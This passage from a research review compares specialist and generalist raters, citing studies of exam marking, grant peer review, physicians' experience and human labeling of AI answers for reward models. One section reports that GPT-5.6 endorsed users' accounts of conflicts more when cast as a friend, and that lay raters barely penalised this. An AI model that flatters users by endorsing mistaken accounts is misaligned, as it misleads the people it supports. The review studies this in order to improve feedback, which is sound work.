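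Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians with such training six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no deliberate errors. By contrast, the national security professionals in the forecasting study by Logg and colleagues gave too little weight to an algorithm's advice. Specialists may resist advice on questions they consider their own area and accept it when it looks like something a colleague would write, but these studies did not test that explanation.

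A developer who looks only at how often an AI judge and a physician agree could mistake this kind of anchoring for progress. Suppose the judge grades 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. A physician grading alone would agree with the 80 correct grades and fix 16 of the 20 mistakes, so the two would agree on 84 answers and 4 mistakes would remain. If seeing the judge's grades first leads the physician to accept half of the mistakes they would have fixed, agreement rises to 92 answers and 12 mistakes remain. The judge appears to match the physician more closely only because the physician approved 8 more of its mistakes.

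## Records of examiners, grant reviewers and clinicians at work

The experiments on anchors and familiar patterns mostly used problems that researchers had designed, but exam boards, research funders and hospitals pay people to make judgments for years, and researchers have sometimes been able to check the results. An examiner with a mark scheme does much the same job as a rater with a rubric. A grant reviewer scores a piece of expert writing and, like most people who rate AI answers, rarely gets the quick feedback that builds sound intuition.

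The checks on these experts' judgments differ in quality. Exam boards compare examiners with a senior examiner, who may make the same mistakes. Studies of grant review can check judgments against later citations, and studies of medicine can check them against patients' deaths.

### Marking exams

In *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (2008), Suto and Nádas tested who can mark a biology exam that students usually take at 16. They published the full study with John Bell in 2011 as *Who should mark what?*. Five groups of seven to nine people used the official mark scheme, practiced on sample answers, and then marked the same 50 answers to each of 23 questions. The Principal Examiner, who led the marking, gave the reference mark for each answer.

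| Group | Marks identical to the Principal Examiner's |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers who had never marked the exam | 92% |
| Biology graduates with no teaching or marking experience | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People with no university education | 87% |

Thirteen of the questions needed only simple marking, such as looking for a particular letter or number, and every group marked these almost perfectly. The other ten required markers to evaluate what the student had written. If the groups were equally good on the simple questions, the whole difference between them came from those ten. On those, the 7-point gap between experienced examiners and people without degrees would be about 16 points, and the gap between biology graduates and other graduates only about 2.

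When Suto and Nádas analyzed the harder questions separately, a marker's highest level of education in any subject predicted accuracy best, followed by their highest level in biology, then teaching experience, then marking experience. They suspect that the main skill is interpreting the mark scheme as its author intended, which most graduates can do. The experienced examiners also tended to have more education, which would explain much of their greater accuracy. With groups this small, the exact order of the factors is uncertain.

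The reference answer probably favored the experienced examiners, because someone who has learned an exam board's habits will match its Principal Examiner more often, whether or not those habits are sound. Boards implicitly treat the Principal Examiner's marks as absolutely correct, according to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, an article from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment. The inexperienced groups came close even by this standard.

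Results in other sciences are similar. In an earlier study of mathematics and physics exams, Suto and Nádas found that subject graduates with no teaching or marking experience marked as accurately as people with both. In *Who should mark our science exams?*, Pointer looked at the answers markers found hardest to mark correctly and concluded that science markers seemed equally well suited to biology, chemistry and physics.

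#### Half an hour of training

Attali (2016) tested scoring experience rather than subject knowledge in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*. Forty-eight workers from Mechanical Turk scored 20 essays from a college-level writing test on a scale from 1 to 6, and saw the correct score after each one. This took 32 minutes on average and was their only training. Eighteen of them scored accurately enough to pass, and 14 of those went on to score 100 more essays. Sixteen raters who had scored thousands of such essays had already scored the same 100.

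The reference score for each essay was the average of the experienced raters' scores. The experienced raters' scores matched this reference more closely, with a typical correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.77 for the new raters. But the average included each experienced rater's own score, which gave that group an advantage. Attali therefore also checked how well each group's scores predicted the same student's results on a second essay and on a test of reading and reasoning. He found no difference between the groups on these two measures.

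The same experienced raters had scored the second essay, so it is not a fully independent check. The reading and reasoning test is independent of those raters, but it measures a related skill rather than essay quality. With so few raters, Attali could also have missed a modest difference.

Differences in severity between raters accounted for 10% of the variation in the experienced group's scores and 5% in the new group's, while unexplained variation accounted for 27% and 34%. The experienced raters' scores also followed essay length more closely. Attali found this surprising, because length is an easy shortcut for a rater who can't judge quality. But longer essays do tend to be better, so the experienced raters may have been right to score them higher.

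The new raters were not typical crowd workers, because 30 of the original 48 had failed the training test. Among those who passed, people with higher training scores later matched the reference more closely. For tasks like this one, a short test on answers with known scores may be a better way to choose raters than experience. It works because most educated adults can already tell good writing from bad and only have to learn how the scale applies. Twenty examples would not be enough to teach them specialist knowledge, such as which drugs interact.

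### Grant reviewers and their own fields

Grant reviewers judge research that hasn't been done yet, so no mark scheme can list the right answers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real funding competition at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers from the school rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

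A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's publications to measure how close the reviewer was to the topic. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, after adjustment for differences between proposals and for how harshly each reviewer generally scored. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the lower scores were not due to the closest reviewers receiving worse proposals.

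The experiment had no reference answer, so this result does not show that the specialists were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. As evidence, they ranked the proposals using only each proposal's closest reviewers, then using all its reviewers, and a proposal's position differed by 32 places on average. When they removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings differed more, but only among the best proposals. They interpret this as specialists seeing subtle differences that others missed, but a shared prejudice among the specialists could produce the same pattern.

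Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those that combined keywords in ways rarely or never seen in earlier research. This penalty did not clearly differ between specialists in the topic and researchers from neighboring fields. All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, and laypeople might have reacted differently.

If specialists who rate AI answers are just as severe, their severity does no harm in preference comparisons, but it can distort scores for single answers when different people grade different topics. For example, if endocrinologists grade the answers about diabetes and physicians from mixed specialties grade the rest, the model could score almost a point lower on diabetes even if its answers there are equally good.

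#### Whether severe judges are also better judges

Makany and Zinovyeva (2026) had the evidence on quality that Boudreau and colleagues lacked. In *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, they analyzed about 60,000 applications to Italy's national qualification system, which academics must pass before a public university can promote them. The system selects each five-member committee at random from eligible volunteers, so some candidates get better-published judges by chance.

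Judges with stronger publication records were stricter. Replacing an average committee member with one whose record was one standard deviation stronger reduced the share of candidates who passed by 1.5 percentage points, from 37%. These judges were also better at telling candidates apart. The candidates they passed went on to get more citations, and the ones they rejected got fewer. If they had only been stricter, they would have rejected more good candidates, and the rejected group's later work would have looked better.

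The judges in this study differed in their success as researchers, not in how close they were to a candidate's topic. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that specialists' harsh scores are errors to correct.

### Better informed and more biased

Reviewers often know whose work they are judging and may gain if their own field gets more money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how this affects grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

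Bias and expertise affect funding differently. Suppose a committee with no related reviewers funds 30% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones. Adding a related reviewer who is biased but no better informed would raise both rates, perhaps to 35% and 25%. Adding one who is better informed but unbiased would widen the gap, perhaps to 35% and 15%. If the reviewer were both biased and better informed, the rates would be 40% and 20%. Li estimated bias as the change in funding that applied at every level of quality, and expertise as the change in how strongly funding depended on quality.

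That required a measure of quality for rejected applications too. Scientists who apply for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research and publish it even if they don't get the money. Li matched the titles of applications to articles that the same scientist published soon afterward, and counted those articles' citations. She used only articles that came out too early for the grant to have affected them, so that reviewers wouldn't get credit for what the money achieved.

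Prominent scientists are cited by more reviewers and may also write better applications. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that applicants cited by permanent members and those cited by temporary members were of similar quality.

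In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li found that each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have. But the committees were also better at identifying good research by related applicants, for whom the link between quality and funding was more than 50% stronger.

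Reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. In the published paper, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

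Citations are a better reference answer than a vote among the reviewers, but they come from the same scientific community. If a whole field overrates a method, its members will fund work that uses it and later cite that work, which makes the reviewers look well informed.

The NIH reviewers Li studied favored work close to their own, while reviewers in the medical school experiment judged such work more harshly. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss applications together. A physician rating a chatbot's answers has no colleague to favor, so the blinded medical school experiment is probably the better guide to AI labeling. Physicians could still be biased in other ways, for example if a surgeon prefers answers that recommend surgery.

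### Disagreement among grant reviewers

A single reviewer's score may carry little information about a proposal, even when the reviewer is well informed. Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated NIH review panels for *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) and examined how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications. Reviewers of the same application did not agree in their scores or written comments. An application's rating seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

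*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two members of the team (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reports that Krippendorff's alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08, close to chance, before the panels met. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Members of a panel had moved toward each other but not toward the decisions of other panels. If a developer has specialists discuss each answer until they agree, their high agreement may likewise reflect only which specialists took part.

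The near-zero agreement probably exaggerates the problem. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they may have been of similar quality, which would lower the coefficients. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found this effect at one of four Norwegian funders. Its reviewers gave the most similar scores to the same application, but its reliability was the lowest of the four because its applications also scored similarly to one another.

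Hesselberg and colleagues also tested their prediction that specialists would agree more. Some reviewers were outside experts chosen for their knowledge of an application's topic, while others sat on general panels. Across 89,284 reviews, the experts instead disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers did, a small difference of about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Reviewers whose role required a more thorough review disagreed about 6% less, so time and effort may improve consistency more than subject knowledge does.

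In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), Stephen Gallo and coauthors similarly found that pairs of highly expert reviewers gave scores slightly further apart than pairs of less expert reviewers did. Expertise made no difference to how often a pair agreed on whether an application deserved funding. Both kinds of pair agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones.

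Neither study had a reference answer, so neither shows that the specialists' scores were worse. Two experts may each notice a different real flaw, and funders may send the most complex applications to outside experts. When specialists score hard, open-ended answers, developers may need to average more scores per answer than they would with generalists, even if each specialist's score reflects more knowledge.

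Where researchers have compared scores with later results, expert panels did worst on close decisions. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which scores one standard deviation worse were associated with 15% fewer citations. But a reanalysis found that nearly all the useful information near the top came from the best 2% of scores. Across the best 20%, the more successful of two grants had the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The line between funded and rejected applications usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%, where the scores were almost useless. These comparisons included no generalists, so it is unclear whether generalists would have done worse.

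### Physicians' years in practice

In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 studies of how physicians' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 studies, older or more experienced physicians did worse on everything measured. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. In only two did they do better on any measure without a later decline. The review counted studies rather than averaging their results, so it does not show how much worse these physicians did.

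Most of the studies tested physicians on current knowledge or checked whether their care followed current guidelines. Experts write those guidelines, and they sometimes make the same mistake. In the 1990s, many experts recommended hormone therapy after menopause to prevent heart disease, but a large trial found in 2002 that the most common combination of hormones did not prevent it. An older physician could have scored lower in a 1990s study for not prescribing hormones for this purpose.

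The main objection is that a survey from a single year cannot separate years in practice from date of training. A physician with 30 years of practice also trained 30 years earlier, so the survey can't show whether that physician's care got worse or whether they learned different medicine in the first place. Hesselberg and colleagues raise the same problem about using reviewers' age as a measure of experience. The distinction matters for labeling because an up-to-date reference might fix a specialist's outdated knowledge but not carelessness that came with routine.

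In 2017, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues judged physicians by patient deaths instead of by guidelines. They studied about 737,000 hospital stays by older Americans whose physicians worked in shifts, so patients had little choice of physician. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that 10.8% died within 30 days if their physician was under 40, compared with 12.1% if the physician was 60 or older. Age made no difference among physicians who treated many patients, so regular practice may protect against whatever makes older physicians' results worse.

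A 2016 study by Simon Goldberg and colleagues followed 170 psychotherapists for about five years on average and compared each one's results over time. Because each therapist was compared only with themselves, differences in when they trained can't explain the changes. The therapists' results, measured by patients' reports of their own symptoms, got very slightly worse with experience. The change was too small to matter to any one patient, but it is evidence that years of work don't reliably improve performance.

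All of these clinicians had professional training, so the studies don't support replacing physicians with laypeople. But they suggest that a developer choosing between two physicians should look at how current their knowledge is before considering their years of experience.

### Tasks where specialists had little or no advantage

Specialists added least when the instructions already contained the subject knowledge. Once a mark scheme lists the acceptable answers, anyone who reads carefully can look for them. The same is true of a rubric for AI answers with a criterion such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance". Someone with medical knowledge still has to write that criterion, but a generalist can probably apply it. A criterion such as "gives appropriate advice for the patient's condition" requires the rater to make the medical judgment, and is more like the ten biology questions on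 which the groups differed.

Experience also added little when raters mainly had to learn how an organization uses its scale and could practice on examples with known scores. Essay scoring met both conditions, and so does much of the work of judging whether a chatbot's answer is clear or well organized.

Grant reviewers had no list of right answers and no agreed way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. On the best proposals, experts agreed with each other no more often than less expert reviewers did. Developers face the same difficulty when they ask specialists to choose between two good answers, one more thorough and the other easier to follow.

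The records contain less evidence that expertise makes judgments worse. Li's reviewers were biased toward work related to their own, but the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. The clearest sign of a disadvantage is in medicine, where the right answer had often changed since the physician trained. Specialists run the same risk when they judge AI answers about recently revised guidelines, tax rules or programming libraries, especially if they rely on memory.

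## Studies in which specialists and generalists rated the same items

The exam studies measured everyone against a Principal Examiner, which favored experienced examiners who had learned that person's habits. Studies in which experts and nonexperts label the same texts or AI answers are the most direct evidence on human feedback, but many have the same problem because experts also supply the labels that count as correct.

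### When experts write the answer key

A hypothetical test of 100 comparisons shows how this can make the better rater look worse. Two experts are each right on 80, and 15 of their 20 mistakes are the same. A generalist is right on 85 and makes mistakes unrelated to theirs. If the researcher uses the first expert's labels as the answer key, the second expert scores 90% and the generalist only 71%, because the key counts the experts' shared mistakes as correct and marks the generalist wrong for avoiding the first expert's mistakes.

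If the two experts' mistakes were also unrelated, the second expert would score 68%, slightly below the generalist. An expert answer key is therefore most misleading when experts make the same mistakes.

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty published a list of seven "myths" about human labeling, including that one expert's label is enough and that experts' labels are better than other people's. They argued that careful people often disagree because a text is ambiguous, and that a single label hides this ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes a similar point about testing language models. When a model's label differs from a human's, either may be wrong, or both readings may be defensible.

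Researchers now often hire two or three experts per item. This shows how much experts disagree, but many studies still treat the experts' average rating or shared verdict as correct.

### Comparisons of chatbot answers

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models.

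Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the expert and crowd-worker pools without treating either as correct. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, although the dataset's creators had assumed that raters within a pool would not vary. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. On these, the pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time. They named opposite winners in 9.2% of cases, and in the other disagreements one pool called a tie.

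Jha does not report how often two crowd workers disagreed, so we can't tell which pool was noisier. The experts agreed with each other on about 5,220 comparisons, and the crowd workers agreed with each other on 2,885 (55%) of those. The crowd workers probably agreed less often on the comparisons that divided the experts, so their overall agreement rate was probably below 55%. It would equal the experts' rate if the crowd workers agreed on about 45% of the comparisons that divided the experts.

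#### How much of the difference could be chance

Random disagreement alone could produce percentages like these. Suppose all four raters came from the same group, and each had a 65% chance of preferring the better answer, 16% of preferring the other and 19% of calling a tie. Two such raters would agree 48% of the time. If we split the four into two pairs and looked only at comparisons where the raters within each pair agreed, the pairs would still give different labels 23% of the time and name opposite winners 9% of the time, which is almost exactly what Jha found.

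Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and raters rarely disagree on easy ones. A mix of easy and hard comparisons would give lower percentages than this calculation, so part of the difference may be real. A sharper test would use only the comparisons where the four raters split two to two. If experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, the two experts would choose the same answer in about a third of these. A much larger share would mean that the two groups have different preferences.

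Two groups with expertise can also differ this much. MT-Bench is a set of questions that tests how well chatbots hold a conversation. The researchers who created it and experts they recruited rated some of the same pairs of answers. Jha found that on the 246 comparisons where the members of each group agreed among themselves, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

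#### What the raters disagreed about

The experts' graduate degrees may have done little to make them agree because most disagreements were not about the subject. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in a sample of MultiPref comparisons on which the four raters disagreed. They did not separate experts from crowd workers, and they could list several causes for one comparison. Length played a part in 38% of cases, formatting in 20%, an unclear request in 20%, and mistakes in the answers in only 14%.

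In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53, and no academic degree would let a rater settle which is better.

In another 10% of cases, the raters disagreed about how technical an answer should be. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. A physicist could be a worse judge of those answers than a layperson if the physicist prefers an explanation that the user wouldn't understand.

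#### Automated judges and rankings

The best evidence that the two pools differ comes from AI judges. Jha had three open language models each judge 2,500 of the comparisons twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. When a model gave the same verdict both times, that verdict matched the crowd's majority label more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These differences would be unlikely if the pools were interchangeable. But when Jha included the comparisons on which a model's verdict changed with the order, the differences shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them could be due to chance.

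Agreement with an AI judge does not show that the crowd was right. The judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Jha first thought that noisier expert labels explained the results, but dropped the idea because the most consistent judges leaned least toward the crowd. The judges may instead have favored the crowd because developers had trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this.

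The choice of rater pool did not change the ranking of the six models, because disagreements on single items mostly canceled out. This was partly luck, since two of the models were so close that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the pool would alter a ranking of ten models 86% of the time and a ranking of twenty almost always.

Training a reward model also combines thousands of labels, so random disagreements should partly cancel out, but a consistent difference in taste would not. Jha suspects that differences between groups of raters carry over into reward models, but did not train any to test this.

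### Factual accuracy, relevance and taste

Whether experts agree more than crowd workers also depends on the quality they are rating. In SummEval, a dataset of 1,700 machine-written summaries of news articles, three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The experts had done research on automatic summarization, so they were specialists in the task, not in the articles' subjects.

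Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha. The experts' alpha was 0.798 on consistency (whether the facts in the summary match the article), 0.588 on fluency, and 0.398 on relevance (whether the summary covers the main points and leaves out the rest). The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every quality. The experts therefore agreed much more than the crowd workers about facts, but less about relevance.

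A rater can check consistency by comparing each statement with the article, but relevance depends on what the rater thinks matters in the story. Experts may have stronger and more varied opinions about that. Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that the crowd workers agreed less because they had a limited understanding of the task.

The experts' agreement was also partly due to the procedure. After the first round of scoring, their kappa was 0.413, lower than the crowd workers' 0.492. Only the experts had a second round, in which they could see their colleagues' scores and rechecked their own where the two were far apart. Their kappa then rose to 0.71. They probably corrected some mistakes, but they may also have moved toward each other's scores, as grant reviewers did after discussion.

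The two groups agreed very little, with the highest alpha between them being 0.247, for relevance. If two groups apply the same standard and differ only in how noisy their ratings are, their expected agreement is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for relevance would be about 0.45. Random error therefore can't explain the gap, and the groups must have used different standards or different parts of the scale. Without an independent reference answer, we can't tell which group was closer to the truth.

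Specialists and generalists can disagree about creative writing without either being wrong. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had AI models and writers with graduate training imitate well-known authors. Readers then chose between the excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from prompts, readers with training in writing strongly preferred the human excerpts, while ordinary readers' preferences were mixed. When the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the readers with writing training preferred the AI's excerpts, and ordinary readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI.

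The trained readers did not know which excerpts came from AI, so they were reacting to the writing itself. Their labels would be the better guide for a developer building a tool for novelists, but could lead the developer of a tool that writes birthday poems to fix things that few users mind.

### Emotional support

Specialists agreed far more than laypeople in a study of emotional support. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They measured three behaviors in the replies: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who was to blame).

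Two raters from a university counseling program coded 60 replies. Ninety-four adults recruited online rated the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply.

| Behavior | Agreement between the experts (weighted kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (intraclass correlation) | Lay raters whose average would be as reliable as one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 11 |
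| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 7 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 8 |

The two coefficients are nearly equivalent with the weights that Chi and colleagues used, so it is reasonable to compare them. The last column comes from the Spearman–Brown formula. Its figure for endorsing is very rough, because the experts' true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because each expert coded all 60 replies and could get used to the scale, while each lay rater saw replies to only one post.

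Chi and colleagues also found that a majority of lay raters marked endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases where both experts had marked it. This comparison is again circular, because the experts' own ratings were the standard and so the experts could not miss anything. On the 0-to-4 scale, the lay raters' average agreed with the experts' average about as well on endorsement (0.41) as the two experts agreed with each other (0.40). Averages are steadier than single ratings, which helps the lay raters here, but their judgments clearly contained some of the same information as the experts'.

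The harder problem for developers is that lay raters' helpfulness ratings barely depended on how much a reply endorsed the person's account. GPT-5.6 endorsed people's accounts more when told to act as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A reward model trained on such ratings would do little to discourage endorsement. The experts were better at identifying specific behaviors, but they did not rate helpfulness, so we don't know whether their overall preferences would have been any more useful than the lay raters'.

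Two AI judges agreed more with the experts than with the lay raters here, the reverse of what happened on MultiPref. The difference may come from the task, since the emotional-support judges had a definition of each behavior, while the MultiPref judges gave an overall preference. Either way, a developer can't assume that the human group that agrees more with an AI judge is the more accurate one.

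### How the person receiving support felt

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of empathy, reports ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers answered 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes. The person who had asked for support sometimes supplied the reference answer.

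By the usual measures, the experts did better. Their median kappa with each other was 0.58, while the crowd's median kappa with them was 0.33. The crowd workers also gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Only one of four crowd workers agreed. The others said the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

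Crowd workers who had an hour of training for one of the schemes still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, even on a question as simple as whether the supporter explored the person's feelings. But on four of the 21 questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with the experts' median rating more closely than two experts typically agreed with each other. For example, on whether the reply expressed warmth or concern, agreement was 0.70 between the crowd and the expert median and 0.53 between experts.

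In one scheme, raters judged how far a reply would make the recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. The recipients had answered similar questions themselves, and their answers are a much better reference than an expert's opinion of how they should have felt. On six of the scheme's nine questions, crowd workers' ratings agreed more closely with the recipients' answers than experts' ratings did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11).

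This is the clearest case here of specialists doing worse against a reference they did not create. But Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers and the people seeking support both gave generous scores out of politeness. Weighted kappa also counts differences in severity as disagreement, so if the experts scored every reply too low but ranked the replies correctly, their kappa would still be poor. That severity would not affect preference comparisons, so the experts might do as well as the crowd on those.

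Good support also has aims other than making someone feel understood. A reply can make someone feel understood by endorsing a mistaken account of an argument, and the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed this. Experts may be better at detecting such endorsement, while laypeople may be better at predicting how the reply will feel.

Specialists and laypeople also look for different things when they set their own criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers what a good AI answer to questions in their field should contain. They put the same question to people who had used a dietitian or tutor. The specialists' criteria were more detailed and relied on knowledge of the field, while the laypeople cared more about whether they could use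 the answer. The study was small and did not test whose criteria led to better ratings.

### Models trained on each group's labels

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on labels that crowd workers, students and an expert gave to the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler of two tasks, the annotators recorded which aspects of the restaurant a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that referred to each aspect.

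Three crowd workers and three students labeled each sentence, and Donhauser and colleagues used majority votes. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when labels are missing or wrong. The model is a version of Meta's Llama, and its score measures how well it labeled 924 new sentences.

| | Crowd workers | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler task: agreement between raters | 79 | 63 | 87 |
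| Simpler task: model trained on the labels | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Harder task: agreement between raters | 32 | 51 | 72 |
| Harder task: model trained on the labels | 65.5 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

Only one expert labeled the training sentences, so the experts' agreement figures come from the two who labeled the 924 test sentences.

On the simpler task, the choice of group hardly mattered. The students agreed with each other much less than the crowd workers did, but their labels produced an equally good model, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have rejected useful data. Two students had misread the guidelines and marked aspects as "neutral" when a sentence didn't mention them. The other students probably outvoted them on most sentences, so the mistake lowered agreement without doing much harm to the final labels.

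On the harder task, this model and the three others in the study all did better with the expert's labels than with the crowd workers' or the students'. Crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long or split one term into several pieces. But some of the gap may come from the test itself, because experts labeled the test sentences and worked out detailed rules for which words to mark, such as how to treat job titles. A model can lose points for following a different but sensible convention.

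The expert also had an advantage, as a doctoral student who had helped create the original dataset and was reviewing its existing labels. The student accepted 1,333 labels, changed 92 and removed 10. The result shows the value of experience with this labeling scheme more than the value of special knowledge of restaurants. It doesn't show how well an expert would have done without existing labels to review.

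### Political texts that divide specialists

Specialist knowledge may not help when the text or the labeling rule is ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues repeated labeling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three of them, all doctoral students in political science, labeled the texts, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. All used the same written instructions and gave yes-or-no labels. Five specialists with doctorates also labeled texts for two of the studies. One task was to decide whether a text presented climate change as a security issue.

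The specialists labeled 20 of the study's texts from their own area, 10 on which the language models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Each figure rests on only about 40 pairs of labels, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss as chance.

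The doctoral students' agreement with each other fell in much the same way. Nakamura and colleagues also found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with the specialists more than they disagreed among themselves. The crowd workers agreed with each other much less than either group did on the texts that were easy for the language models, and about as little as the other groups did on the difficult ones. In this study, careful readers with general training in political science performed about as well as specialists in the topic, but crowd workers did not. The students were not laypeople, so their results can't show how well a careful person from outside the field would have done.

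In one of the other studies, the instructions were vague about when a text counted as discussing an adversary's domestic politics. After the students rewrote them with more precise definitions and guidance for mixed cases, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had seen the texts before, which may have helped, but such a large increase suggests that many of their earlier disagreements came from the unclear rule. A specialist asked to settle those cases under the old instructions would have given one person's reading of that rule.

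## Studies of expert panels that disagree about AI answers

The political scientists who labeled ambiguous texts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Panels of specialists who rate AI answers often have similar trouble agreeing. Most studies of these panels include no generalists, so they can't show that specialists are worse raters than generalists. But they can help explain why specialists disagree, which matters to a developer deciding whether to average their labels.

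### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In the most detailed of these studies, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it. One drinker hints that evenings have become "more... elaborate", while another says that hangovers are ruining their work. Four language models wrote 90 answers each.

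Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and practicing on sample answers. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

| Quality | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | 32 |
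| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | 16 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | 14 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 12 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | 12 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 9 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 8 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 8 |

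The last column comes from the Spearman–Brown formula. The reliabilities are intraclass correlations of the "absolute agreement" kind, and researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor. The reliabilities may be low partly because the answers were of similar quality, as with the grant applications that had all won funding. The disagreement looks milder when measured in points, since a typical rating was about half a point from the average of the three.

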